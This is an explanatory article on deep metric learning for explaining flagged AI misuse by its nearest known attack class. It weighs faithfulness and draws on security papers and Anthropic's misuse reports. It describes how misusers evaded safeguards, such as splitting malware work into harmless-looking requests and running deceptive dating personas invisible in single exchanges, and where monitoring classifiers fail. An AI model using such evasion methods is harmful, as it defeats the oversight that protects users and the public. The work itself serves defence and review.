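# Explaining flagged AI misuse by its nearest known attack class: how deep metric learning does it, and whether reviewers can trust the reason

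## What the reviewer is shown, and what it is supposed to explain

A nearest-known-class explanation is a short statement for a person reviewing possible misuse of an AI system. It names the known type of attack or misuse closest to the case, as measured by a neural network, and often includes a share or a score. The network is trained with deep metric learning, which moves examples with the same label close together and examples with different labels apart. A program can then place a new case among the labelled examples and find those nearby.

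The idea comes from network security. Nandakumar, Schiller and colleagues (2022) proposed it in *Zero Day Threat Detection Using Metric Learning Autoencoders* for zero-day attacks, by which they meant attacks that use new methods. The group, at the professional-services firm Deloitte, wanted to save time for threat hunters, the analysts who check alarms on a company's network, by showing them which known attacks the system placed near a suspicious event. Oddly, the analyst gets the name of a known attack as the explanation of an event that the system has just marked as unlike any known attack. Whether that name amounts to a reason matters a good deal when a reviewer at an AI company is deciding whether to ban an account.

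### How a misuse review runs

Anthropic's web page *Threat Intelligence* describes how the company, which develops the Claude models, handles misuse. Staff detect concerning activity through automated tools, the enforcement team, outside intelligence partners and public sources. Investigators work out what the actor was doing and how. They attribute the activity to a person or organisation when the evidence allows, and disrupt it by banning the accounts. The company uses the findings to improve its safeguards and shares some of them with governments and others outside the company.

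Classifiers do much of the detection. These programs check users' requests for possible harm, and check Claude's answers before or after they are delivered. Investigators also use tools that summarise large volumes of conversations to find patterns of misuse, according to Anthropic's *Detecting and countering malicious uses of Claude* (2025). Anthropic also detects misuse through user reports, at least on services covered by the European Union's Digital Services Act, according to its *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026).

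Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts between January and June 2026, or roughly 63,000 a day, so people almost certainly read only a small share of the cases. In the same months, the company received 398,000 appeals and overturned 42,000 bans. Many bans were therefore wrong, though these counts don't separate mistakes by reviewers from mistakes by automated rules.

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), its September threat report, describes fully investigated cases of activity that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. They span seven harm areas: hacking and other cyber operations, covert influence campaigns, surveillance, fraud, misuse of biology, work on conventional weapons, and distillation (training another model on Claude's answers, here covertly and without permission). Anthropic chose the cases because they were notable or new, so they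 are a poor guide to what a reviewer sees on an ordinary day.

In May 2026 a biological-safety classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application. The proposed research would have made the mosquito-borne chikungunya virus more transmissible and better at evading immunity. The application suggested that the researchers were civilians, but the work was to take place at a military institute, and that combination led to a wider investigation. Investigators traced the request to a platform that gave dozens of life scientists access to Claude from countries where Anthropic does not offer it. Anthropic banned the associated accounts, but the operator was back within days. Much of the evidence that settled the case, such as how the traffic was routed, was not in the text the classifier had blocked.

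A nearest-known-class explanation is for cases where a system flags an item and a person then has to make sense of it. Some investigations start without an automated flag. Anthropic found a Russian propaganda operation in the Central African Republic through a tip from the All Eyes on Wagner project, and a network of fake grassroots posts in Kenya through a tip from OpenAI.

### One flagged item

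Anthropic's outline of its workflow does not mention any such explanation, so take an invented case. An account spends an afternoon getting an AI assistant to write forty short notices to the employees of a freight company. Employees have until Friday to sign in to a new help desk, and the account also wants a sign-in page in the company's colours. An automated system marks the account as possible misuse, which makes it a flagged item. Beside the conversation the reviewer finds one line:

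> closest known class: credential phishing, 6 of 10 neighbours

Credential phishing means tricking people into typing their passwords into a page the attacker controls. It is a known class here, meaning a type of misuse with labelled examples in the training data.

The trained network behind the line, called an encoder, turns the conversation into a list of numbers. Each list is a position in the latent space. If the lists had only two numbers, the latent space could be drawn on graph paper, and items at (1, 2) and (4, 6) would lie 5 units apart, because √(3² + 4²) = 5. Real encoders use longer lists (Nandakumar and colleagues used five numbers for each network event), but distance is calculated the same way. The program finds the ten labelled examples nearest to the flagged item and counts their labels. Six are credential phishing, and the other four might be three fake invoices and a technical-support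 scam.

"6 of 10" means that six of the ten nearest examples are phishing, not that there is a 60 per cent chance that the account is phishing. It also doesn't show how far away those examples are, and all ten could be far from the account.

The reviewer does not yet know that the help desk is a chatbot whose operator wants the employees' conversations, rather than their passwords, to sell as training data for other AI models. If the metric-learning model's own training data contain no example of that scheme, the account is a novel item, and counting neighbours cannot produce the right name because its true type is not among the known classes. The scheme is invented, but a similar trade exists. Anthropic found that the Chinese company SenseTime had bought transcripts of people's exchanges with Claude from vendors, after intermediaries had logged them.

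How many items count as novel depends on how narrowly the classes are defined. Anthropic called the attacks in its cyber cases "familiar" and wrote that none depended on an entirely novel technique. But the same report lists software for conventional weapons as a kind of misuse the company had identified only since its previous report, in November 2025. Labels fixed that month would probably have had no class for the group in Yemen that used Claude to write guidance software for rockets. So attackers can use old techniques and still produce items that fit none of a company's labels.

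### Four questions behind one line

A reviewer could take the line about credential phishing as the answer to any of four questions. To keep the questions separate, suppose a simple rule flagged the account for sharing a payment card with accounts the company has already banned.

| Question | Answer in the invented case | What the line contributes |
|---|---|---|
| Why did the system flag the item? | The shared payment card | Nothing |
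| Which class does the system assign? | Credential phishing, by a count of neighbours | The correct answer |
| What does the item resemble in the world? | Phishing in its wording, covert data collection in its purpose | Half the answer |
| What should the reviewer do? | Open the sign-in page and find out what it collects | A hint |

These are easy to confuse, and the original proposal does so. Nandakumar and colleagues used two autoencoders, networks that compress their input and then try to rebuild it, with a large rebuilding error marking an unfamiliar event. The first, trained on harmless traffic, picks out anomalies. The second, trained on known attacks, picks out the anomalies that look new. The system then counts neighbours in the second network's latent space, a step they named closest attack type attribution. This count is related to the novelty check because they share an encoder,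 but it does not raise the alarm. Even so, they wrote that it gives threat hunters "some indication of why the model made its prediction". They also expected this one count to expose false alarms that were really known attacks, suggest how the malware would behave, and give the hunter a starting point.

The question about resemblance is probably harder for AI misuse than for network traffic, because the text the reviewer sees can be typical of harmless use. The September report describes a studio in China that used Claude to run more than 4,700 invented personas on dating apps it advertised as fully human. At least 25,000 people talked to them in two weeks. The studio's instructions to the model looked like those of an ordinary roleplay or companion service, and, according to Anthropic, neither the deception nor the money-making was visible in any exchange. An encoder given only those exchanges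 might well place them among companion chats, which would describe the text accurately but miss the deceptive operation behind it.

Splitting up the work has a similar effect. An Iranian actor divided the work of building malware and a phishing portal into web-development requests that each looked harmless. Claude refused nine out of ten of the openly malicious requests, but Anthropic found its safeguards less consistent against the divided ones. What a flagged item resembles can therefore depend on whether the encoder receives a single message, a conversation or a whole account.

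A reviewer also needs more than the correct class to decide what to do. In two of the biology cases, researchers used Claude to design or redesign toxins in projects they framed largely as a search for medicines. The biological classifier let most of the work through, as it was designed to. Anthropic banned the accounts because the researchers were using Claude from regions where the company does not offer it, so a reviewer would have needed to know their location even with a perfect description of the science.

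### Faithful, plausible and useful

*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) distinguishes two properties that researchers who explain language models often confuse. An explanation is faithful if it accurately reflects the process that led the model to its output, and plausible if people find it convincing. An explanation can also be useful, meaning that it helps reviewers make better decisions, or equally good ones in less time.

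For the freight-company account, the line is plausible under almost any reading, because the notices do look like phishing. Whether it is faithful depends on what it is meant to explain. It is faithful as an explanation of how the system assigned the class, because the count of neighbours produced the label. If it is presented as the "reason for flag", it is false, because the payment card caused the flag.

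A line that faithfully reports the assigned class can help or harm a review. One reviewer reads "credential phishing", looks for stolen passwords, finds none and closes the case, while the operator continues collecting conversations. Another opens the sign-in page, a usual step with suspected phishing, and discovers the chatbot. The line helped the second reviewer even if they wrongly believed it gave the reason for the flag.

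A faithful explanation can also be unconvincing. If the nearest examples had been lottery scams, perhaps because the encoder had come to rely on deadlines and links, the explanation would have looked silly, and a reviewer might have ignored it even though it accurately described what the system did.

Jacovi and Goldberg invented a cleaner case of an explanation that is useful but not faithful. Their imaginary system highlights words in a text as the supposed grounds for its answer. It highlights random meaningful words when the answer is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users soon make better decisions with the highlights than without them, because sensible-looking highlights go with correct answers. But the highlights have no connection to how the model decided, so better decisions don't prove that an explanation is faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg thought it more dangerous to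 assume an explanation is faithful because it is convincing. In their example, a judge takes an unfaithful explanation of a reoffending prediction for the model's real reasoning. A reviewer who cites "phishing" as the ground for a ban is in a similar position.

They also argued for asking how faithful a method is, and on which inputs, rather than whether it is faithful. An explanation simplifies, so someone can nearly always find an input on which it misleads. For nearest-known-class explanations, the obvious division is between inputs that belong to a known class and inputs that do not.

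### Where the evidence comes from

As of early December 2026, no published research seems to test these explanations on AI misuse reports, though companies may have run private trials. The closest published work is a detector for jailbreaks, which are prompts that try to get a language model past its safety rules. In *Jailbreak Detection on Large Language Models via Contrastive Prototype Structures*, Qiu and Li (2026) trained an encoder to separate harmful from benign text, grouped each class into four to twelve clusters, and used the centre of each cluster as a prototype. Their detector scores a new prompt by comparing its distances to the nearest harmful and nearest benign prototypes. In this detector, closeness produces the flag, so reporting the two distances would faithfully answer the first question in the table.

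The detector is nearly as accurate as a conventional classifier on top of the same encoder. It scored 94.1 per cent against 94.4 on a benchmark of harmful and benign prompts, and 80.5 against 82.2 on one of questions with their answers. On conversations that spread an attack over several messages, accuracy rose from 77.2 to 89.3 per cent when the detector received all the user's messages so far instead of only the latest. But Qiu and Li used just two labels, harmful and benign. Their clusters have no readable names, and no reviewers took part. Performance also fell when they trained on one benchmark and tested on another. Across twelve such pairings, the detector wrongly flagged an average of 33 per cent of benign items and missed 26 per cent of harmful ones. Both rates were below 7 per cent on the benchmark of prompts when the encoder was trained for it. A new kind of misuse could easily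 differ more from the training data than a new benchmark does.

The remaining evidence is by analogy from security, where the approach is in current use. *Few-Shot Network Intrusion Detection Using Online Triplet Mining* (2026) combines metric learning with a vote among nearest neighbours to recognise network attacks. In *Neural Fingerprints for Malware Analysis* (2026), the nearest stored example belonged to the correct malware family for 94 per cent of test samples. *Whetstones* (2026) matches program behaviour to prototypes of 14 techniques from ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' methods, and caught 77 of 80 recorded sequences. Both results are for attacks whose class the system already had. For unknown attacks, *Whetstones* falls back on a separate anomaly detector.

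The analogy with malware is good for the mechanics, since distances and neighbour counts work the same way whatever the encoder takes in, but it is weaker for the labels. Nandakumar and colleagues had malware that their firm had run in its own laboratory, so they knew what each sample was before encoding it. An AI company mostly has its reviewers' earlier judgements about what somebody was trying to do, and any item they mislabelled can become a neighbour of the next flagged item.

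## Choosing the labels and training the latent space

The labels determine what closeness in the latent space means, as an early experiment with handwritten digits shows. Hadsell, Chopra and LeCun (2006), in *Dimensionality Reduction by Learning an Invariant Mapping*, took thousands of images of 4s and 9s, added copies shifted sideways by 3 or 6 pixels, and trained a network to place similar images close together. At first they counted two images as similar when their pixels nearly matched, and the network sorted the images into five clusters, one for each sideways position. Then they changed only the list of similar pairs, adding pairs that matched each image with its shifted copies. The clusters disappeared, and the network placed shifted copies of a digit almost on top of one another.

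A company that trains an encoder on AI misuse needs a list like this too, and usually derives it from labels.

### Four ways to label one account

Suppose investigators have uncovered what the freight-company account was really doing and want to add it to the training data.

| Label by | Label for this account | What training would place nearby |
|---|---|---|
| Technique | Fake sign-in page | Password thieves who build similar pages |
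| Harm | Covert data collection | Other schemes that harvest private conversations |
| Actor | The operator's case number | The same operator's other accounts |
| Wording | Deadline notice to staff | Phishing, and real notices from IT departments |

Harm labels come closest to what a reviewer has to decide, but the text may not show the harm. An encoder trained on them could distinguish the dating-app chats from ordinary companion chats only by an incidental feature, such as the operator's phrasing. Actor labels could help a company recognise a banned operator who comes back, but they give little information about what the operator is doing, and a new operator has no label. A program can assign wording labels, but an encoder trained on them learns little beyond the surface of the text. Technique labels describe things a reviewer can check, and a shared vocabulary already exists for hacking.

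In practice, people mix these schemes. In its August 2025 threat report, Anthropic named one case after an actor (a Chinese group that used nearly all the tactics in the ATT&CK catalogue), another after a technique ("no-code malware") and another after a harm (a romance scam bot). Mixing schemes is harmless in a table of contents, but in training data two nearly identical pieces of malware could get different labels, one for the actor and one for the technique, and training would push their embeddings apart.

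### Technique labels on 832 banned accounts

Anthropic has tried technique labels on real misuse. In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) analysed 832 accounts it had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. They chose accounts with enough detail to label, so the set is not a representative sample of all bans. They summarised each account's activity, extracted the attacker's methods from the summary, and matched those methods to entries in version 18 of ATT&CK. Any method missing from a summary therefore got no label. ATT&CK separates tactics, which are an attacker's aims at some stage, from techniques, the ways to achieve them. The mapping produced 13,873 observations, covering 482 techniques and all 14 tactics.

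Developing malware was the most common use, found in 560 accounts (67 per cent). Only 54 accounts (6.5 per cent) used Claude for lateral movement, or getting from one compromised machine to others on the same network. The median account used 16 techniques.

That last number is a problem for metric learning, which requires deciding whether two items are the same or different. If one shared technique is enough to make two accounts similar, malware development alone makes 45 per cent of all possible pairs similar. If their lists of techniques have to match exactly, hardly any pairs will count as similar. A team could label single requests instead of accounts, or choose one main technique for each account, but the labels would then depend heavily on who chose them.

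The most common labels are also poor indicators of danger. Guru and colleagues gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100 by adding up the actor's threat profile, the model's contribution and the actual or potential impact. The number of techniques an account used correlated only weakly with its score (0.27). Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year’s worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026) reports that the least skilled actors used about 16 techniques on average and the most skilled about 20. Lateral movement was the best marker of risk, with an average score of 56.4 for accounts that used it, compared with 46.8 for all accounts.

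In a spying campaign that Anthropic disrupted in November 2025, the attackers used 30 techniques across 13 tactics. Several low-risk accounts used more techniques, but the campaign scored the maximum of 100 because of the software its operators had built around Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. The software let the model carry out successive stages of an attack with little human input. ATT&CK has no entry for this kind of orchestration, or for an AI deciding during an attack what to do next. Anthropic is discussing possible changes with MITRE, which maintains the catalogue.

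All 13,873 observations fitted an existing entry, so a team could label every item and still have no label for the behaviour that mattered most. These labels would give an encoder no training signal for separating the spying campaign from a medium-risk account with the same 30 techniques.

### From labels to distances

Training repeats one step many thousands of times. A program takes some labelled items, measures the distances between them in the latent space, and calculates a penalty called the loss. It then adjusts the encoder's weights slightly to reduce the loss. The main methods differ in which items they compare.

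The pairwise contrastive loss, in the form that Hadsell and colleagues gave it, compares two items at distance D:

> similar pair: ½D²
>
> dissimilar pair: ½ max(0, m − D)²

The number m is a margin, the distance beyond which a dissimilar pair adds no loss. With m = 1, a dissimilar pair at distance 0.4 has a loss of ½ × 0.6² = 0.18, and training pushes the two items apart. At distance 1.2 the loss is zero, so training stops pushing them. Training pulls the two items in a similar pair together at any distance. Without dissimilar pairs, the encoder could reach zero loss by giving every input the same output.

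The triplet loss compares three items: an anchor A, a positive P with the same label, and a negative N with a different one.

> max(d(A,P)² − d(A,N)² + α, 0)

Here d is distance and α is the margin. Suppose the anchor and the positive are two phishing conversations and the negative is a fake invoice. The squared distance from the anchor is 0.5 to the positive and 0.6 to the negative, and the margin is 0.2, so the loss is 0.5 − 0.6 + 0.2 = 0.1. The anchor is already closer to the positive than to the negative, but the difference of 0.1 is less than the margin. Training moves the positive closer to the anchor, the negative further away, or both. Once the squared distances reach 0.45 and 0.65, for example, the loss is zero and this triplet no longer affects training.

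Schroff, Kalenichenko and Philbin (2015), in *FaceNet*, used this loss, also with a margin of 0.2, to train a face-recognition network at Google. They preferred it to a pairwise loss because a pairwise loss pulls all the pictures of one person towards a single point. A triplet loss lets the pictures spread out, provided that other people's stay further away. This would suit a class like phishing, which includes fake bank pages as well as messages from invented colleagues. However, *Rethinking preventing class-collapsing in metric learning with margin-based losses* (2020) questions the belief that margins keep a varied class from shrinking to a point.

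Security researchers still use the triplet loss. In *Addressing Malware Family Concept Drift with Triplet Autoencoder*, Guldemir, Olukoya and Martínez-del-Rincón (2025) combined it with a penalty for errors in rebuilding the input, and trained an encoder that turns 1,376 features of an Android app into 32 numbers. They left out each of eight malware families in turn and checked whether the system recognised it as unfamiliar. The system's overall F1 score, which reflects both misses and false alarms and has a maximum of 1, was 0.81, compared with 0.62 for CADE, an earlier system with a pairwise loss. The new encoder still scored 0.78 with a cut-off rule like CADE's, so most of the gain seems to come from the encoder, though the two systems may differ in more than their losses.

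### Which triplets to use

Ten classes with 100 items each give 89 million triplets, so a program has to choose which ones to train on. In the worked example, the positive is at a squared distance of 0.5. If the negative is at 0.7 or more, the triplet is easy, and the encoder learns nothing from it because the loss is zero. If the negative is between 0.5 and 0.7, the triplet is semi-hard, because the negative is farther away than the positive but not by enough. If the negative is below 0.5, the triplet is hard, because the negative is closer than the positive.

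Training on the hardest triplets is risky because mislabelled items look exactly like hard cases. If a reviewer has filed a phishing account under fake invoices, the program will treat it as a negative for the phishing accounts around it and keep pushing it away from where it belongs. Schroff and colleagues warned of this with mislabelled faces, and it is probably worse for misuse data, where the labels are judgements about intent.

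The other problem is total collapse, where the encoder gives every input the same output. A hard triplet with squared distances of 0.9 and 0.3 has a loss of 0.8. If the encoder collapsed, both distances would be zero and the loss would fall to 0.2, so training on very hard triplets can push the encoder toward collapse. Schroff and colleagues found that this could happen early in training and that semi-hard negatives helped to avoid it.

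Choosing at random avoids that risk but produces many easy triplets. In *Autoencoder-based Deep Metric Learning for Network Intrusion Detection*, Andresini, Appice and Malerba (2021) blamed random choice for the poor convergence of triplet networks. To avoid choosing, they trained one autoencoder on normal traffic and another on attacks, then used the two networks' reconstructions of each anchor as its positive and negative. But their system classifies an event by its distance to a reconstruction, so it has no real past case to show a reviewer. Guldemir and colleagues still chose at random, taking an item from a random class, another from the same class and one from a different class.

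Roth, Milbich and colleagues (2020), in *Revisiting Training Strategies and Generalization Performance in Deep Metric Learning*, trained the same network with the triplet loss on photographs of cars, then tested it on car models that were not in the training data. With random triplets, the nearest neighbour showed the same car model for 70.6 per cent of photographs. Semi-hard triplets gave 72.5 per cent, and picking negatives from across the range of distances gave 79.1 per cent. They also compared 14 losses under equal conditions and found much smaller differences than the literature had suggested. A team with limited time should probably spend it on choosing triplets rather than finding the newest loss, although these results are for images and may not carry over to conversations.

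### Rare classes

Programs train on small batches of items, and a rare class can be missing from most batches. Fewer than 12 of Anthropic's 832 accounts used Claude for remote services such as remote desktop connections. With 11 such accounts and random batches of 32, only about one batch in fifteen would contain at least two of them, the minimum needed to form a similar pair to learn from.

The usual remedy is to choose the classes for each batch first, then take the same number of items from each. Schroff and colleagues put about 40 faces of each person into batches of around 1,800. Roth and colleagues got good results with only two items per class, which left room for more classes in each batch.

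Balanced batches also have drawbacks. In Lycos2017, a standard collection of network traffic, some attack classes have as few as 11 examples while harmless traffic has more than a million. An encoder that sees the same 11 examples repeatedly can memorise them instead of learning what they have in common. Balancing also removes information about how common each class is. A flagged item halfway between a common scam and a very rare one is more likely to be the common scam, but the distances won't reflect that.

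### Many examples at once, or one proxy per class

The supervised contrastive loss compares an anchor with every other item in the batch. Khosla, Teterwak and colleagues (2020), in *Supervised Contrastive Learning*, defined it for encoders whose outputs all have length 1. For such outputs the dot product measures similarity, from −1 for opposite directions to 1 for the same direction. The loss for an anchor z is the average, over all positives p, of

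> −log [ exp(z·p/τ) ÷ Σ exp(z·a/τ) ]

where the sum runs over every other item a in the batch and τ, the temperature, controls how strongly the loss favours the closest items. Suppose the anchor has one positive with similarity 0.8 and two negatives with similarities 0.6 and 0.1, and τ is 0.1. The positive then has 88 per cent of the total, and the loss is −log 0.88, or about 0.13. The closer negative accounts for more than 99 per cent of what is left. The formula therefore concentrates on hard negatives by itself, and Khosla and colleagues could do without a separate method for finding them.

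*A Theoretical Framework for Preventing Class Collapse in Supervised Contrastive Learning* (Lee, Oh and colleagues, 2025) starts from an earlier proof that this loss is lowest when every class has shrunk to one point and all the points are equally far apart. With m classes of equal size, the similarity between any two of these points is −1/(m − 1). If a company used the seven harm areas in Anthropic's September report as its labels and training reached this minimum, fraud would be as far from hacking as from misuse of biology. A reviewer could then learn nothing from the second-nearest class about which kinds of misuse resemble each other. Real training stops short of the minimum, so some resemblance between classes usually survives, but the loss does nothing to preserve it.

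Proxy losses use fewer comparisons. Movshovitz-Attias, Toshev and colleagues (2017), in *No Fuss Distance Metric Learning using Proxies*, replaced the positives and negatives with proxies, which are points learned along with the encoder that stand in for real examples. Training converged three times as fast as with other triplet methods. With one proxy per class, a few wrong labels also do less damage, because each proxy represents a whole group. However, according to *Proxy Anchor Loss for Deep Metric Learning* (2020), such a loss never compares one item with another, so it cannot use the finer relations between them. If an encoder is trained this way, the distance to the phishing proxy would be a more fitting explanation than "6 of 10 neighbours", because it is closer to what the encoder learned.

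### Collapse into fewer dimensions

An encoder can output 128 numbers and still use only a few directions in the latent space. The equal spacing that Lee and colleagues describe needs only m − 1 dimensions for m classes, so seven classes would fit in six dimensions, and two labels such as "harmful" and "benign" would fit on a line.

This matters most for classes that are not in the training data. Roth and colleagues measured how evenly different encoders spread the training items over the available directions. Encoders that spread them less evenly did worse on unseen classes, with correlations stronger than −0.63. In a small artificial example, the training data contained the features needed to tell the unseen classes apart, but the network had discarded them. To counter this, they occasionally swapped the positive and the negative during training, which pushes items of the same class apart.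 With the triplet loss, this raised the share of car photographs whose nearest neighbour was correct from 79.1 to 81.2 per cent.

Other methods can also keep the latent space from collapsing. Lee and colleagues analysed combining the supervised loss with one that ignores the labels and treats each item as its own class. With the right balance, members of a class stay distinct from one another but remain closer to each other than to other classes. *Anti-Collapse Loss for Deep Metric Learning Based on Coding Rate Metric* (2024) adds a term that spreads out the class proxies.

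A team can also look for structure inside a class after training. Guldemir and colleagues ran a clustering program on their latent space and found that one malware family, FakeInstaller, formed two groups. Giving each group its own centroid cut the average distance between an item and its centroid from 1.46 to 1.07. With only one centroid, some typical members of the family would have looked like outliers.

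### What the losses leave free

The triplet loss requires only that the squared distance from an anchor to an item with a different label exceed the squared distance to an item with the same label by at least the margin. It does not fix the distances themselves, so in the worked example, squared distances of 2.5 and 2.6 would give the same loss of 0.1 as 0.5 and 0.6. *Provable Accuracy Collapse in Embedding-Based Representations under Dimensionality Mismatch* (2026) likewise describes triplet tasks as preserving comparisons between distances rather than their lengths. The pairwise loss is stricter, since it pulls similar pairs towards zero distance and pushes dissimilar pairs at least m apart. Beyond m, however, the loss is the same whether two classes are near neighbours or at opposite ends of the space. None of these losses has a term for an item whose class is missing from the labels,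 so a novel item's position depends on weights learned from the known classes.

Wilkie, Hindy and colleagues (2026), in *A Novel Contrastive Loss for Zero-Day Network Intrusion Detection*, measured where such items land. They trained an encoder on network traffic with an ordinary contrastive loss, leaving out two types of attack. Then they measured how far harmless traffic and the unseen attacks were from the centroid of harmless traffic, using cosine distance, which runs from 0 for the same direction to 2 for opposite directions. The unseen attacks averaged 0.000025, closer to the centroid than harmless traffic itself, which averaged 0.00185. Yet a vote among nearest neighbours worked fairly well in the same latent space, with an average recall of 0.88. The loss had separated the items from one another, but the centroid did not represent its class well.

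Their own loss uses only harmless items as anchors. It adds the average of d² over pairs of harmless items to the average of (1 − d)² over pairs of one harmless item and one attack, where d is the cosine distance rescaled to run from 0 to 1. This pulls harmless traffic together and pushes known attacks to the opposite side, without requiring the attacks to resemble each other. In the main test, on two types of attack absent from training, a network trained with this loss wrongly flagged 0.5 per cent of harmless traffic when set to catch 95 per cent of the attacks, compared with 16.6 per cent for a network trained with the ordinary contrastive loss. This is a large improvement, but a test on two attack types from one dataset is weak evidence.

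The same measurements are less encouraging for explanations. With the new loss, the average distance from the harmless centroid was 0.004 for harmless traffic, 0.043 for unseen attacks and 1.92 for known attacks. Wilkie and colleagues describe the unseen attacks as lying at right angles to the centroid, but that would be a distance of 1. A threshold can catch unseen attacks at 0.043, but they are still much closer to harmless traffic than to any known attack, so an explanation based on the nearest class would label them harmless.

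The way a system measures closeness also has to suit the loss. When Wilkie and colleagues scored traffic by its distance to the nearest harmless example instead of the centroid, the chance that an attack scored as more suspicious than a harmless event fell from 0.9996 to 0.645. In a version that also names the type of attack, they gave each known class its own projection, and therefore its own space. That version was much better than the ordinary contrastive network at telling unseen attacks from known classes (0.974 against 0.721 on the same kind of measure) and slightly less accurate on the known classes (99.5 against 99.8 per cent). But it measures distances to different classes in different spaces, so "nearest" no longer refers to positions in a single space.

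## Producing the explanation for a flagged item

With a trained encoder, a team can explain a flagged item by searching once for the nearest stored examples. Nandakumar and colleagues proposed this method, but most of their experiments tested the detector that flags items. Only a test on known attacks and four published examples concern the explanations.

### The Deloitte system

The design with two autoencoders came from an earlier paper by the same group, *Zero Day Threat Detection Using Graph and Flow Based Security Telemetry* (Redino, Nandakumar and colleagues, 2022). The group first trained a single autoencoder on harmless traffic and three types of attack, then checked whether its rebuilding error was larger for a fourth type. The AUC was only 0.72. AUC is the chance that a detector scores a randomly chosen positive case (here, a new attack) above a randomly chosen negative one, so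 guessing would get 0.5. They then trained one autoencoder on harmless traffic, as the anomaly detector, and another on known attacks, as the novelty detector.

Each event is a record of one connection between two machines, including its duration, ports and volume of data. The program adds numbers that describe each machine's place in the network, such as how many other machines it connects to, but leaves out the addresses so that the autoencoders can't memorise them. With these additions, the anomaly detector's AUC across several networks rose from at most 0.79 to above 0.99.

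Nandakumar and colleagues kept the anomaly detector much as it was and changed how they trained the novelty detector:

> loss = β × rebuilding error + γ × triplet loss

The weights β and γ bring the two parts of the loss to a similar scale. The first part makes the encoder keep enough information to rebuild the event. The researchers used semi-hard triplets and drew about the same number of anchors for every pair of classes, so that training would also separate the rare classes. The latent space still occasionally collapsed into fewer than five dimensions, which they had to check for.

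### Nine attacks held out in turn

To imitate a new attack, the researchers trained the novelty detector on eight of nine attack types and tested whether it marked the ninth as new. They repeated this for every type, with and without metric learning. The missing type made up less than 2 per cent of the test events, because new attacks are rare on real networks.

| Average over nine held-out types | Rebuilding error only | With metric learning |
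|---|---|---|
| Precision (share of alarms that were right) | 0.82 | 0.85 |
| Recall (share of the new attack's events caught) | 0.65 | 0.71 |
| AUC | 0.91 | 0.91 |

The gain is modest and uneven. AUC fell from 0.94 to 0.87 for ransomware and from 0.97 to 0.93 for worms. Nandakumar and colleagues saw the improvement mainly in small classes that had done badly before, but the two largest classes gained about as much. Recall rose from 0.45 to 0.54 for remote-access trojans (940,000 events) and from 0.29 to 0.39 for infostealers (430,000 events), which steal passwords and other data.

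These figures may also be optimistic. In the earlier paper, Redino and colleagues set the novelty threshold to maximise precision while keeping recall mostly above 0.5, and chose input features by the AUC on a held-out attack. Both steps seem to require examples of the supposedly new attack, which a company would not have. The later paper probably used a similar procedure.

Redino and colleagues found that nearly all their false alarms were known attacks that the system had mistaken for new ones, rather than harmless traffic. If that still held with metric learning, the precision figure implies that about 15 per cent of the alarms in the average test were known attacks, and a count of neighbours could identify their class. The other 85 per cent were new attacks, so the right name was not available.

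### Neighbour accuracy on known classes

In a separate test, Nandakumar and colleagues trained the novelty detector on all the attack types and classified test events by their nearest neighbours. When k, the number of neighbours counted, was small, accuracy averaged 0.88 without metric learning and 0.93 with it. As k grew, accuracy fell much faster without metric learning, so the triplet loss had evidently produced more solid clusters.

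Every test event belonged to a known class, so the 0.93 supports using neighbours to recognise false alarms but can't be assumed to hold for the new attacks that the system is meant to find.

Even for known classes, a score like this depends on how the testers divided the data. Sharma, Saini and Behl (2026), in *The Split Protocol Decides the Result*, trained a model to recognise types of service, such as video calls and online games, from encrypted traffic. The model scored 0.992 out of 1 when they assigned connections to the training and test sets at random, but 0.567 when they kept all connections from one recording in the same set. In the random split, a simple decision tree given only the recording's identity scored 0.983. On a second dataset, grouping by recording day made no difference, but testing on servers absent from training cut the score from 0.78 to 0.59.

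Deloitte's malware collection held more than 100 million connections from hundreds of malware samples, or hundreds of thousands per sample on average. If connections from one sample were on both sides of the split, some of the 0.93 may come from recognising the sample rather than the type of attack. A company testing an encoder on misuse reports should keep all conversations from one account, and preferably from one operator, on the same side. Otherwise the nearest neighbour of a phishing message could be the same person's previous phishing message.

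Accuracy also drops on classes the encoder was not trained on, even if labelled examples of them are available for comparison. In a test on 17 such families in *Neural Fingerprints for Malware Analysis*, the nearest stored example belonged to the correct family for 73.1 per cent of samples.

### Four published attributions

For attacks that really were missing from training, Nandakumar and colleagues published four results.

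| Held-out attack | Closest known class | Share of neighbours |
|---|---|---|
| Scanning | Interrogation | 0.34 |
| Botnet | Command and control | 0.32 |
| Command and control | Downloader | 0.29 |
| Infostealer | Downloader | 0.28 |

The pairs are plausible. Scanning and interrogation both involve probing other machines, and a botnet is a group of hijacked machines that receive instructions through command-and-control traffic. Downloaders, which fetch further malware, are less obviously connected to infostealers.

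In each case, at least about two thirds of the neighbours belonged to classes other than the one named. An even spread over the eight remaining classes would give each 0.125, so the named class stood out. But with a share of 0.34, the runner-up could have had 0.33, making the choice between the two nearly arbitrary, or no other class could have had more than 0.10. The paper gives neither the other shares nor the value of k, and it is unclear whether each figure describes a single event or an average over the class.

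An average could hide a lot of variation. In a plot of the latent space with botnets held out, the known attacks formed clusters while the botnet events were more spread out, so two events from the same new attack could easily have different nearest classes.

The nearest known class to held-out botnets is command and control, but the nearest to held-out command and control is downloaders. These results can be consistent because nearest neighbours need not be mutual. If botnets are at 0 on a line, command and control at 3 and downloaders at 5, botnets are closest to command and control, which is closest to downloaders. The two results also come from different latent spaces, because holding out a different class means training a new encoder.

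For the same reasons, the sensible-looking pairs are weak evidence that the method works. Nandakumar and colleagues suggested checking whether classes similar to the held-out one receive higher shares, but they had no independent measure of similarity, and they showed results for four of the nine classes. In a better test, analysts would rank the similarity of all nine classes before seeing any neighbours. Nandakumar and colleagues also did not test the attributions with threat hunters. They consulted threat-hunting teams about targets for precision and recall, but they did not measure whether the explanation saves time, as they expect it to.

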